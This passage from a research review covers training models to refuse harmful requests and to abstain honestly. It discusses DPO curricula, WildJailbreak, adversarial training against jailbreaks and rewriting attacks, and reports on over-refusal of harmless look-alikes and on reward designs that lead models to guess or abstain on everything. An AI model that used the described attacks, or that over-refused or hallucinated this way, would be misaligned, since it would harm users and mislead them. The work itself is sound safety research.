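Here $t$ is a token's position in the answer and $y_{<t}$ is the text before it. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction was 3.3 after standard DPO, which makes a typical unsafe token about 27 times less probable, and 9.0 after Staged-Competence, which makes it about 8,100 times less probable. This may explain why prefilling worked less often, because the model was unlikely to continue with harmful text even after a harmful opening.

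The total reduction across all measured positions was about three times as large as with standard DPO, and the reduction between positions 20 and 100 was 2.7 times as large. The method seems to have strengthened the whole effect by a similar factor rather than moving it deeper into the answer, as one would expect if reference updates simply let the model move further from its start. The gap between the log-probabilities of safe and unsafe answers also grew to about 2.5 times its size under standard DPO, with jumps when the reference changed.

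A model that assigns a lower probability to harmful text is not always better. Yi's answers got slightly worse with five passes per stage, so the researchers reduced the number to four. They attribute the decline to over-optimization, the same kind of risk that *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* associates with a weak constraint.

### Does a stronger base model gain more?

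Kumar and colleagues also compared three sizes of Qwen3. Staged-Competence reduced the share of harmful answers by 1.6 percentage points more than standard DPO at 1.7 billion parameters, 13 points at 4 billion and 29 points at 8 billion. For jailbreaks, the advantage was 5 points for the smallest model and 26 to 27 for the other two. At first sight, stronger models seem to benefit much more from a curriculum.

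Much of the pattern comes from standard DPO, which got worse as the models got larger. With Staged-Competence, between 2% and 8% of answers were harmful at every size. Standard DPO can have left at most about 10% of answers harmful at 1.7 billion parameters, so there was little room for improvement, but it left 33% harmful at 8 billion. A method that brought every model down to the same low rate would show a larger gain where standard DPO did worse, even if the larger models learned nothing extra from the training order.

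The three models also differ in more than size. One developer removed the safety training from the two smaller models, and another prepared the 8-billion-parameter one. The same pattern could appear if the second developer's method left its model harder to retrain. Each size had only one training run, and the result for the largest model was unusually good. Staged-Competence left 4% of its answers harmful in that run, but an average of 13.3% in the main experiment, which used three seeds and slightly less training data and showed a gain of 24.8 points. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that model strength matters. It also varies the curriculum rather than the difficulty of the data, so it doesn't test whether stronger models need harder examples.

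The amount and quality of data seem to matter as well. Staged-Competence trained on three quarters of the pairs still did better than standard DPO trained on all of them. Trained on half, it did better on Llama but worse on Qwen, where 46% of its answers were harmful, compared with 33% for standard DPO. On a noisier set of 45,175 pairs, it reduced harmful answers from 58.5% to 23.2% on Qwen but only from 72.2% to 65.6% on Llama. These results also come from single runs.

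The benefit may be small for developers who start with a model that already refuses harmful requests. Kumar and colleagues repeated the training on the original versions of their three models, with safety training intact. Standard DPO left at most 6.7% of answers harmful on any of the three collections, and Staged-Competence reduced that rate by at most 2.9 points. These tests used plain harmful requests, so a larger benefit against jailbreaks is possible.

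### Why order did not help with helpfulness data

For helpfulness, Gao and colleagues found that leaving out the hardest pairs made a difference, but the order of the rest did not. This conflicts less with the Staged-Competence results than it seems to, because the schedule that contributed most to them also reduces the model's exposure to hard pairs, though it never removes them completely.

The two teams' hard pairs also differed. Some of the hardest pairs in Gao and colleagues' training data had wrong labels or required skills the model lacked. Putting such pairs last does not make them useful and may even do more harm. Kumar and colleagues had removed most of the wrongly labelled pairs. A model that usually complies with harmful requests can also learn to refuse a hard one without learning a new skill such as arithmetic or another language. Finally, Kumar and colleagues' staged methods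 updated the reference model between difficulty levels, whereas Gao and colleagues kept it fixed.

The choice of test may matter just as much. Kumar and colleagues compared five methods on held-out pairs from the training collection, and their accuracies at ranking the safe answer above the unsafe one were within about three percentage points of one another. Curri-DPO was slightly more accurate than Staged-Competence on Llama and Qwen, even though Qwen trained with Curri-DPO gave far more harmful answers to unfamiliar requests. Gao and colleagues judged the effect of training order by chat win rates on prompts similar to the training data, which might not have revealed a benefit for unfamiliar requests.

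## Refusal: hard harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes

The Staged-Competence results leave open whether a developer should prefer harder prompts for refusal training. A harmful prompt can be hard because it disguises the request or because a particular model often answers it, and a harmless prompt can be hard because it looks harmful. Several teams have varied these kinds of difficulty separately and found that training on hard harmful prompts alone tends to make a model refuse too much.

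### Plain and disguised prompts

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a dataset of 262,000 prompt-answer pairs that later studies still use. Its plain harmful prompts are direct requests for something dangerous, and its adversarial harmful prompts disguise such requests with tactics that the researchers found in real chat logs. Each kind has a harmless counterpart. Plain harmless prompts use alarming words or sensitive topics innocently, and adversarial harmless prompts look like jailbreaks but contain no harmful request.

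The researchers fine-tuned the base 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 300,000 general instructions, with all refusals removed, and added different kinds of WildJailbreak data. The table gives the attack success rate on three sets of harmful prompts and the refusal rate on adversarial harmless ones. The jailbreak templates come from a separate collection.

| WildJailbreak data added | Plain harmful | Adversarial harmful | Jailbreak templates | Adversarial harmless (refused) |
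|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain harmful | 5.0% | 58.2% | 49.3% | 2.0% |
| Plain harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Adversarial harmful | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 54.8% |
| Adversarial harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

Training on disguised harmful requests did not fully protect the model against plain ones, even though people recognize plain requests much more easily. Training on plain requests gave even less protection against disguised ones. Kordi and colleagues found a similar pattern with exam questions, where training helped most on questions close in difficulty to the training questions.

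The adversarial harmless prompts prevented over-refusal and also made the model more resistant to jailbreaks. A model trained on adversarial harmful prompts alone was only slightly more resistant to the jailbreak templates than one trained on plain harmful prompts. Adding adversarial harmless prompts cut the templates' success rate from 44.3% to 16.0%. This may be because the same disguises then appear around both harmful and harmless requests, so the model has to base its refusals on the request itself. The runs with harmless prompts may also have had more data in total, but quantity alone is unlikely to explain the drop, since adding plain harmless prompts to plain harmful ones lowered the rate by only 5.6 points.

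### The hardest half of a model's own failures

Gupta and colleagues tested which adversarial harmful prompts to train on. They took 5,000 prompts from WildJailbreak and scored them separately for two models that already had safety training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each model answered each prompt 64 times, and three automatic judges voted on whether each answer was harmful.

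The larger model gave no harmful answers to 2,607 of the prompts and only harmful answers to five. The team excluded both groups because the first gave the model no failures to correct and the second provided no safe answers of its own to train on. This left 2,388 eligible prompts for the larger model and 2,488 for the smaller one.

"Hard" is relative here. For the larger model, a prompt fell in the hardest half of the pool if about 9% or more of attempts produced harmful answers, and only a tenth of the pool had a rate of 60% or more. In the easier half, 39% of the prompts had produced a harmful answer exactly once in 64 attempts. The team compared the hardest half with a random half, which on average contains half of the hard prompts. The experiment therefore probably understates the difference between training on hard prompts and training on easy ones.

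They trained each model by SFT on one half or the other, in a single pass. In further runs, they alternated the harmful prompts with an equal number of look-alikes, which were adversarial harmless prompts from WildJailbreak that the model had answered helpfully at least once. They tested the trained models on six held-out sets, five of which appear in the table. The harmful columns show attack success rates and the others show refusal rates, so lower is better in every column.

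| Model and training data | Harmful, WildJailbreak | Harmful, WildGuardMix | Look-alikes, WildJailbreak | Look-alikes, WildGuardMix | Ordinary harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22.4% | 20.2% | 4.5% |
| 8B, hardest half | 2.1% | 0.3% | 83.8% | 80.4% | 32.0% |
| 8B, random half | 3.1% | 0.9% | 78.6% | 74.3% | 35.7% |
| 8B, hardest half and look-alikes | 5.1% | 2.9% | 49.0% | 51.2% | 14.3% |
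| 8B, random half and look-alikes | 7.9% | 4.4% | 30.0% | 39.8% | 16.7% |
| 3B, before training | 20.1% | 6.5% | 14.3% | 21.8% | 5.1% |
| 3B, hardest half | 1.1% | 0.0% | 90.0% | 94.1% | 55.1% |
| 3B, random half | 0.9% | 0.0% | 91.4% | 92.3% | 43.5% |
| 3B, hardest half and look-alikes | 3.4% | 1.8% | 66.2% | 72.5% | 19.0% |
| 3B, random half and look-alikes | 6.8% | 3.8% | 52.4% | 54.5% | 13.7% |

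Without look-alikes, the choice of harmful prompts made little difference. Both halves brought attack success close to zero, so neither could do much better than the other, and both made the models refuse most look-alikes.

When the training data included look-alikes, training on the hardest half protected models better than training on the random half. Attack success on WildJailbreak was 5.1% compared with 7.9% for the larger model, and 3.4% compared with 6.8% for the smaller one. But the models trained on the hardest half also refused 11 to 19 percentage points more look-alikes. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a model may learn to make finer distinctions from the easier attacks in the random half.

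The mixed training did less well on WildGuardMix, which comes from a different source than the training prompts. The larger model's attack success rate was 3.2% before training, 2.9% after training on the hardest half with look-alikes, and 4.4% after training on the random half with look-alikes. Neither version made it much safer, but its refusal rate on look-alikes rose from 20.2% to 51.2% with the hardest half and 39.8% with the random half. The smaller model, which was easier to attack before training, did become somewhat harder to attack.

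On the sixth set, ClearHarm, which contains plainly harmful requests, attack success was at most 1.7% after any training that included harmful prompts. Fine-tuning the larger model only on ordinary harmless prompts raised attack success from 1.1% to 6.8%, so some harmful prompts may be necessary just to preserve a model's existing safety training.

### A stricter threshold or better discrimination?

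Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates a model's ability to recognize harm from its general readiness to refuse. It treats a model as if it gave each request a score for apparent harm and refused any request above a threshold. If $H$ is the share of harmful requests the model refuses and $FA$ (for "false alarms") is the share of harmless ones it refuses, then

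$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(FA)\big]$$

where $z$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Discrimination, $d'$, is the distance between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests, in standard deviations. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains. A lower $c$ means that the model refuses more readily.

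Gupta and colleagues do not report these quantities, but their WildJailbreak figures allow a rough calculation. Before training, the larger model avoided a harmful answer to 88.5% of the harmful prompts and refused 22.4% of the look-alikes. If every answer that was not harmful counts as a refusal, then

$$d' = z(0.885) - z(0.224) = 1.20 + 0.76 = 1.96$$

The table gives the results of the same calculation for the other versions of the larger model.

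| Training data | Discrimination $d'$ | Criterion $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.96 | −0.22 |
| Random half and look-alikes | 1.94 | −0.44 |
| Hardest half and look-alikes | 1.66 | −0.81 |
| Random half | 1.07 | −1.33 |
| Hardest half | 1.05 | −1.51 |

None of the training improved discrimination. Training on the random half with look-alikes left it almost unchanged and made the threshold stricter, and training on the hardest half made the threshold stricter still. If the original model had kept its $d'$ of 1.96 and moved its threshold just far enough to reach an attack success rate of 5.1%, it would have refused about 37% of the look-alikes. The model trained on the hardest half refused 49%, so selecting hard examples seems to have made the threshold stricter without improving discrimination.

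The evidence that hard selection worsened discrimination is weaker. WildJailbreak's test set has about 2,000 harmful prompts but only about 250 look-alikes, which gives each $d'$ a standard error of about 0.1. The gap of 0.28 between the two mixed runs is about twice its standard error, and each run used a single random seed. For the smaller model, training on the hardest half or a random half, each with look-alikes, gave nearly the same $d'$ (1.41 and 1.43), down from 1.91 before training. The smaller model lost more discrimination than the larger one, but there is no consistent sign that hard selection works better for stronger models.

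The calculation also combines two different measures, harmlessness and refusal. An answer can be harmless without being a refusal, such as when the model gives general safety advice or misunderstands the request. If all the harmless answers from the model trained on the hardest half were refusals, but five percentage points of those from the model trained on the random half were not, the difference in $d'$ between them would disappear. The original model may have given even more harmless answers that were not refusals, in which case its true $d'$ was below 1.96.

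Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) avoided this problem in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* by counting refusals on both harmful and harmless requests. They gave 13 models system prompts with different priorities, such as refusing unsafe requests or answering directly. After accounting for other factors, the priority explained about 29% of the remaining variation in the criterion (how readily a model refuses), but only 8% of the remaining variation in discrimination (how well it tells harmful requests from harmless ones). All 13 models refused more readily when told to prioritize refusal. Discrimination differed mainly between models. A system prompt is not training, but the result shows that a model's refusal rate can easily change while its ability to recognize harm stays much the same.

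Measured refusal rates depend on how refusals are detected. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a search for typical refusal openings found refusals in 32.8% of GPT-5 mini's answers, while a judge that considered the whole answer found them in 20.9%. The rates also depend on which harmless look-alikes are used. The models in that study refused at most 2.8% of XSTest prompts but between 15.2% and 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer set. A low refusal rate on XSTest, such as the 1.1% or less for Staged-Competence, is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle harder look-alikes.

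### Pairs on either side of the boundary

Harmless prompts can help a model learn which requests to refuse if they are similar enough to the harmful ones. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. They generated pairs of prompts, one harmful and one harmless, on the same subject. In one pair, the harmless prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in a 2020 refugee policy, and the harmful one asks the model to argue that its enforcement of the policy was malicious. Many people would consider the second request legitimate opinion writing, and the researchers acknowledge that where to draw the line is a choice for whoever deploys the model.

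Training only on refusals of harmful political prompts also reduced unsafe answers to other kinds of harmful prompts, but it made the model refuse many safe prompts too. After four passes through the data, refusal of harmful political prompts rose from 9.5% to 84.8%. On three safety tests covering many kinds of harm, unsafe answers fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. The model also refused 74% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 2% before training.

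Most of the general safety gain disappeared when the researchers controlled over-refusal. They combined a similar set of political refusals with about 5,000 general harmless prompts, paired with the model's own answers. After 12 training passes, XSTest over-refusal averaged 3.0% over two runs, but 20.6% of answers on the general safety tests were unsafe, not far below the original 26.3%. The model still refused 76% of harmful political prompts, so it had learned the narrow policy, but much of the apparent transfer to other harms was a general readiness to refuse.

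To help the model distinguish harmful prompts from harmless look-alikes, the researchers added the harmless halves of about 5,000 pairs to the political refusals. On 1,539 held-out pairs, refusal of the harmless halves fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while proper refusal of the harmful halves fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%. Both figures count refusals, so the signal detection calculation is more reliable here. The model discriminated better, with $d'$ rising from 1.84 to 2.89, and also became less ready to refuse, with $c$ rising from −0.48 to 0.29.

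The same thing happened in a second model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1. Without the pairs in its training data, it refused 85.3% of the harmful halves and 82.0% of the harmless ones, so it hardly distinguished them. With pairs whose harmless halves had been checked, it refused 81.0% of the harmful halves and 28.7% of the harmless ones. The drop in harmless refusals is much larger than the variation between random seeds, which never exceeded 6.5 percentage points for the harmless halves in the runs the team compared.

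However, the improvement did not extend to XSTest. In the matched comparisons, adding the pairs left over-refusal on that benchmark at 13.2% for Qwen3-8B and raised it slightly, from 18.0% to 19.2%, for the other model. The held-out pairs came from an earlier set of prompts but were generated by the same method, so they closely resemble the training pairs. It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from difficulty. General harmless prompts were not enough, since Qwen3-8B still refused 53.0% of the harmless halves after training with them. But the team did not report a run with an equal number of obviously harmless political questions, which would show whether the prompts had to be close to the boundary or only about politics.

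In the same study, López-Ávila and colleagues created training answers by instructing the model to refuse harmful prompts and checking that it had. A single attempt failed for 19.9% of the prompts, and discarding these would remove many of the hardest examples. When the team kept such prompts and gave them generic refusals, XSTest over-refusal after four passes was 25.2%, compared with 15.2% without them. Both runs also included harmless prompts with answers from another source. When the model's own answers replaced those, over-refusal was 4.4% with the hard prompts and 5.2% without them. The source of the harmless answers therefore affected over-refusal more than including the hardest harmful prompts did.

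### Attacks harder than those in training

Developers can't collect every attack in advance, so they need training that also protects a model against stronger and less familiar ones. Adversarial training tries to do this by attacking a model and training it on those attacks. Developers often repeat the process with new attacks on the updated model, so the examples, unlike those in a fixed dataset, stay hard as the model improves.

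*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) compared the effects of training on attacked examples in models from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Most of the models were classifiers, which label a text, such as spam or not spam, and the attacks were meant to change a correct label. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 attacked examples to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved, so the models were not simply learning to give one label more often.

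Larger models needed fewer attacked examples than smaller ones to become equally robust, but they needed more computation. Models of every size remained protected against a stronger version of the training attack. When the attack text appeared in a somewhat different part of the prompt, larger models kept most of their protection, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted attack text at the very beginning of the prompt, which was further from its position in the training examples.

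Howe and colleagues also trained models on a weak attack and tested them on a much stronger one. Attack success against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, but larger models gained little. This fits the prediction that stronger models need harder examples. The team suspects a simpler cause: the small models started with almost no resistance, so they were easy to improve. The experiment comes closer than most to testing whether the value of hard examples depends on model strength, although classifying text is a much narrower task than deciding when and how to refuse.

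Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, tested whether assistants need training on attacks as hard as those they will face. They studied attacks that add text to a harmful request, which tend to be more effective when the added text is longer. For a simplified transformer that learns linear regression, they proved an upper bound on the error under attack. The part of the bound that depends on the length of the attacks grows with

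$$\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}$$

Here $M_{\text{test}}$ is the length of the added text in the test attacks, and $M_{\text{train}}$ is its length in the training attacks. The ratio is 0.55 for a model trained on attacks of length 10 and tested on attacks of length 30, and also for one trained at length 20 and tested at length 120. Doubling the training length therefore allows for test attacks four times as long.

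Experiments on five instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters agreed with the formula when the training and test attacks were of the same type. The correlation between attack success and the ratio was above 0.7 in every model. Training on attacks that added 20 tokens of text reduced attack success by at least 30%, even when the test attacks added up to 120 tokens. Training on 50 added tokens took up to 60% longer than training on 20 or 30.

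Harder training examples did not consistently help against a different type of attack, in which another language model rewrites the request. This attack succeeded against one model, Vicuna-7B, 84% of the time without adversarial training, 42% after training on 20 added tokens, and 55% after training on 50. Against another unfamiliar attack, based on fictional scenarios, training on 20 tokens was enough to reduce the success rate to zero. Fu and colleagues assessed helpfulness by chat win rates, which fell after the training but don't measure how often the models would refuse harmless look-alikes.

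Variety seems to matter more than difficulty for protection against unfamiliar attacks. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train one language model to rewrite harmful requests until they succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The attacking model received no known jailbreaks, so it had to find its own. The team then trained Llama to refuse about 800 of the successful rewrites, along with plain harmful requests.

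The Llama model initially refused nearly every plain request and answered nearly every rewrite, so most groups of answers in GRPO contained no contrast to learn from. After GRPO alone, it refused only 48% of the rewrites. The team then sampled more answers and used the model's best refusals for SFT, with ordinary harmless instructions as half of the data. For rewrites that the model still never refused, another model wrote the refusal.

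The researchers tested the result on five families of attack absent from the training data. An automatic judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how much usable harmful content it contained, and the average score fell 43.2%, from 0.479 to 0.272. When they repeated the process with successful attacks from a single known family, the score fell 28.6%. Both training sets consisted of attacks that had worked, so the difference probably comes more from their variety than from their difficulty. The protection was uneven. Scores fell only 20% to 28% against an attack that adapts over several turns, and on one of the two test sets, translated requests produced slightly more harmful content than before.

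The defended model also refused too many safe prompts. It refused none of 100 ordinary harmless instructions, but it complied with only 44.4% of the safe prompts in XSTest, and with only 8% of those set in a safe context such as a game or a story. It refused 99% of the unsafe prompts. Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that the over-refusal is understandable because real jailbreaks often use fiction and role-play, but a novelist or gamer with an innocent question would still get a refusal. The harmful half of the SFT data was full of fictional framings and the harmless half consisted of ordinary instructions, so the model could succeed in training by treating fiction as a warning sign. Replacing some of the ordinary instructions with harmless stories and role-plays would test whether a model can keep the protection without that shortcut.

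## Honesty: training on questions the model can and cannot answer

The honest response to a factual question depends on what the model knows. By contrast, a request for a scam message is harmful whichever model receives it, so a developer can choose the right response without studying the model. In honesty training, a hard example is often a question whose answer the model doesn't know. Training the model to give the correct answer teaches it to assert something it doesn't know, while training it to say "I don't know" teaches it to abstain. Much research on honesty tries to replace confident false answers, called hallucinations, with abstentions without losing correct answers.

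### One question, three target answers

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) includes the question "Where is Benedict located?", which the model never got right. The correct answer was Hubbard County, and the model's guesses included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas. A developer could fine-tune the model on this question with at least three different target answers.

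The first is "Hubbard County". From this, the model can learn the fact itself, which helps only with questions about Benedict. It can also learn to name a place whenever someone asks where something is, even if it learned nothing in pretraining that indicates the answer. That habit affects every question about an unfamiliar place, and most of the resulting answers will be wrong.

For questions the model cannot answer, the training response can also be "I don't know". If the training data includes questions the model can answer, with their real answers, the model can learn to abstain only when a question is unfamiliar. It could instead learn a shortcut, such as abstaining on every question about a small town, and then withhold answers it knows.

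The third is "Hubbard County. I am unsure." The model still practises guessing, but it also learns to mark its guesses, so a user can decide whether to rely on them.

A stronger model might already be able to say where Benedict is. For that model, "Hubbard County" is an easy and honest target, while "I don't know" would teach it to withhold an answer it could give. The same dataset can therefore make a model more or less honest, depending on which questions the model could already answer.

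### Which facts are worth training on

Gekhman and colleagues tested the effect of training a model on facts it knows well, slightly or not at all. They used PaLM 2-S, a raw Google model, and short questions about facts from Wikidata, a public database. They asked each question with ten different prompts and recorded the model's top answer and 16 random samples for each prompt, or 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories by how often these answers were right. Next, they used SFT to train copies of the model to give the correct answers, each copy on the same number of questions from a single category, and tested every copy on the same mixture of new questions.

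| Training questions | Answers before training | Share of all questions | Accuracy, stopped early | Accuracy, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Top answer always right | 24% | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Maybe known | Top answer sometimes right | 23% | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Weakly known | Only random samples ever right | 17% | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% | 37.5% | 25.8% |
| Natural mixture | All of the above | 100% | 43.5% | 41.8% |

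The best training questions were those the model sometimes answered correctly. Training on them instead of on highly known facts raised accuracy on new "maybe known" questions from 60.1% to 69.9% and barely lowered accuracy on facts the model knew well. Swayamdipta and colleagues had also found, in a different kind of task, that examples on which a model's predictions vary are better for training. But a natural mixture of questions did just as well if training stopped early, so a developer may only need to include such questions, without filtering for them.

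Training on unknown facts reduced accuracy the most, and the harm appeared late in training. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the point of best accuracy on a separate set of questions, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing them from the data made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned all of them. A model trained only on unknown facts then answered 55.8% of the highly known test questions correctly, compared with 98.4% for one trained on highly known facts. Before this training, the model could answer those questions correctly every time.

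The researchers fitted a simple equation to this pattern:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of training examples, and $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. If half of the examples are unknown, the equation predicts an accuracy of 40.6% once the model has learned all of the known examples and none of the unknown ones, and 36.4% once it has learned them all. In the training run with this mixture, accuracy fell by the same amount, from 43.0% to 38.8%.

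Gekhman and colleagues kept seven types of fact out of the training data, and learning unknown facts of other types still lowered accuracy on these seven, though by less (a coefficient of −3.0 instead of −8.3). For example, learning where an obscure town is can make a model worse at saying who founded a company.

This is one of the few honesty experiments that directly vary difficulty for a particular model while holding the number of examples fixed. It uses accuracy on short factual questions as a proxy for hallucination. Because it covers only one model, it can't show whether a stronger one would benefit from different questions. A stronger model would presumably be familiar with more of the facts, so its "maybe known" questions would be more obscure. That would fit the prediction that the best difficulty rises with model strength, but nobody has tested this with the same method.

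### How unfamiliar examples set the default answer

If a model can't work out the answer to a training question, it can still reduce its loss by learning what answers to such questions tend to look like. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, call this an intelligent blind guess. It is the single distribution of answers that gives the lowest total loss over all the unfamiliar training examples:

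$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the target answer or reward for example $i$. In SFT, the best blind guess is to give each answer a probability equal to its frequency among the unfamiliar examples. If half of them have the answer B and half C, a model that gives B and C a probability of 0.5 each has an average loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Spreading the probability evenly over A, B, C and D would double the loss to 1.39.

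Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would respond to unfamiliar questions with the guess it had learned from unfamiliar training examples. They trained Llama 2 7B, a raw pretrained model, on multiple-choice questions, and the answer to every unfamiliar one was B or C. On familiar test questions, the model favoured the right letter. As the questions became less familiar, its predictions approached 50% B and 50% C, even when the right answer was A or D.

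They then varied the target answers to trivia questions. They measured how unfamiliar each question was by sampling 12 answers from the model and counting the wrong ones. They trained one copy of the model on correct answers only, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. They trained a second copy to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it abstained more often as the test questions became less familiar. A third copy's training data contained "I don't know" just as often, but on randomly chosen questions, and it abstained at about the same rate on familiar and unfamiliar questions. Which questions had "I don't know" as the target therefore mattered more than how many did.

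The same idea applies to reinforcement learning, where the blind guess is whatever earns the most reward on average. Kang and colleagues gave a right answer +2 and a wrong one −3. A model that guesses at random among four options earns

$$0.25 \times 2 + 0.75 \times (-3) = -1.75$$

on average. When abstaining also cost 3 points, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions, because −1.75 is better than −3. When abstaining cost nothing, it abstained. With that second reward, an answer is worth giving only if its chance of being right is above 60%.

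These experiments vary the target answers, not the difficulty of the questions. Studies of difficulty need to report both, because the same hard questions could make a model more or less honest depending on the target answers. These experiments may not explain every hallucination that follows from learning new facts, though. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), learning new facts made the words of their answers more probable even in unrelated contexts. A model could therefore name Hubbard County too often without having learned a general habit of guessing.

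### Training models to admit ignorance

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) introduced *R-Tuning*, an early method for teaching abstention that used targets like the third one in the Benedict example. They asked a model each training question once. They added "I am sure" to the correct answer if the model had answered correctly, and "I am unsure" if it had not. They then fine-tuned the model on these extended answers for a single pass.

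They scored models by average precision. To calculate it, they ranked a model's answers from most to least confident and averaged the share of correct answers above each possible cut-off. The score is high if the model is confident mainly when it is right. They trained the models on half of the subjects in MMLU and in ParaRel, a set of factual questions. The table gives scores on the other half.

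| Base model | ParaRel, ordinary SFT | ParaRel, R-Tuning | MMLU, ordinary SFT | MMLU, R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 68.4% | 69.4% | 26.1% | 24.8% |
| LLaMA-7B | 78.1% | 74.6% | 66.4% | 68.7% |
| LLaMA-13B | 64.1% | 77.3% | 67.4% | 77.4% |

On the largest model, R-Tuning beat ordinary SFT by 13 points on ParaRel and 10 on MMLU, while the other two models gained little or did worse. The smallest scored about 25% on MMLU, the score expected from random guessing among four options, so it had little knowledge to separate from ignorance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method scales well, which is plausible on MMLU, where R-Tuning itself improved with model size. On ParaRel, however, much of the 13-point gap arises because ordinary SFT scored 14 points lower on the largest model than on the 7-billion-parameter one. Both methods also trained on all the questions, easy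 and hard, so the comparison tests the effect of the target answers rather than of question difficulty.

Gekhman and colleagues tried the second target, replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". When half the training questions were unknown and training was stopped early, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore answered 36% of all test questions correctly and 22% incorrectly, compared with 43% and 57% after training on the real answers. Accuracy on the questions it answered was still 61.8% after 50 passes through the training data, so relabelling seems to have prevented much of the damage that unknown facts caused late in training.

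A developer first has to decide which questions count as unknown. As with pass rates, too few samples can make a question look impossible, and *REIN* (2026) notes that its estimates depend on the sampling settings. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of R-Tuning that treats a question as uncertain when the model's ten answers vary a lot. This version needs no answer key, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time, and the method would then label that answer "I am sure".

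### Rewarding abstention

Recent work mostly uses reinforcement learning, which lets the boundary between known and unknown questions move as the model improves. Rewarding only correct answers makes models less honest in one respect, because it encourages them to guess when they should abstain. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning could cut models' refusals of unanswerable questions by more than 80%. They then replaced 10% of the training data with maths problems that lacked necessary information. This largely restored appropriate refusals, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems, and the improvement carried over to factual questions. The added problems worked like harmless look-alikes in refusal training, since they resembled ordinary problems but called for a different response. No solver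 could answer them, though, so the results don't show what happens with questions that only a stronger model could answer.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained on one set of factual questions, CRAG, and tested on three others. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps, Llama's share of wrong answers fell from 64.7% to 16.0% when it answered from memory, while its share of right answers fell only from 10.5% to 8.2%. In a version where the model could consult retrieved documents, the researchers selected CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly. The TruthRL model abstained on 84.5% of these and answered the rest wrongly, while models trained only for accuracy gave wrong answers to nearly all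 of them.

With this reward, the difficulty of the training questions affects how often a model abstains. GRPO reinforces an abstention whenever the group contains more wrong answers than right ones, because the average reward is then below the abstention's score of 0. If a hard question gets one right answer, two abstentions and five wrong answers, the average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71. The right answer then gets an advantage of 2.12, each abstention 0.71 and each wrong answer −0.71, so the model learns to abstain more often on a question it can sometimes answer. If an easy question gets five right answers, two abstentions and one wrong answer, the average is 0.5 and each abstention gets −0.71, which discourages abstaining.

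A pool of mostly hard questions could therefore teach a model to abstain on everything. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports this collapse and calls it the abstention trap. Early in training, groups with only wrong answers and abstentions outnumbered the other groups that affected abstention. Lowering the reward for abstaining doesn't help in those groups as long as it stays above the reward for a wrong answer, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of six wrong answers and two abstentions, each abstention gets a normalized reward of 1.73 whether its original reward is 0 or 0.5.

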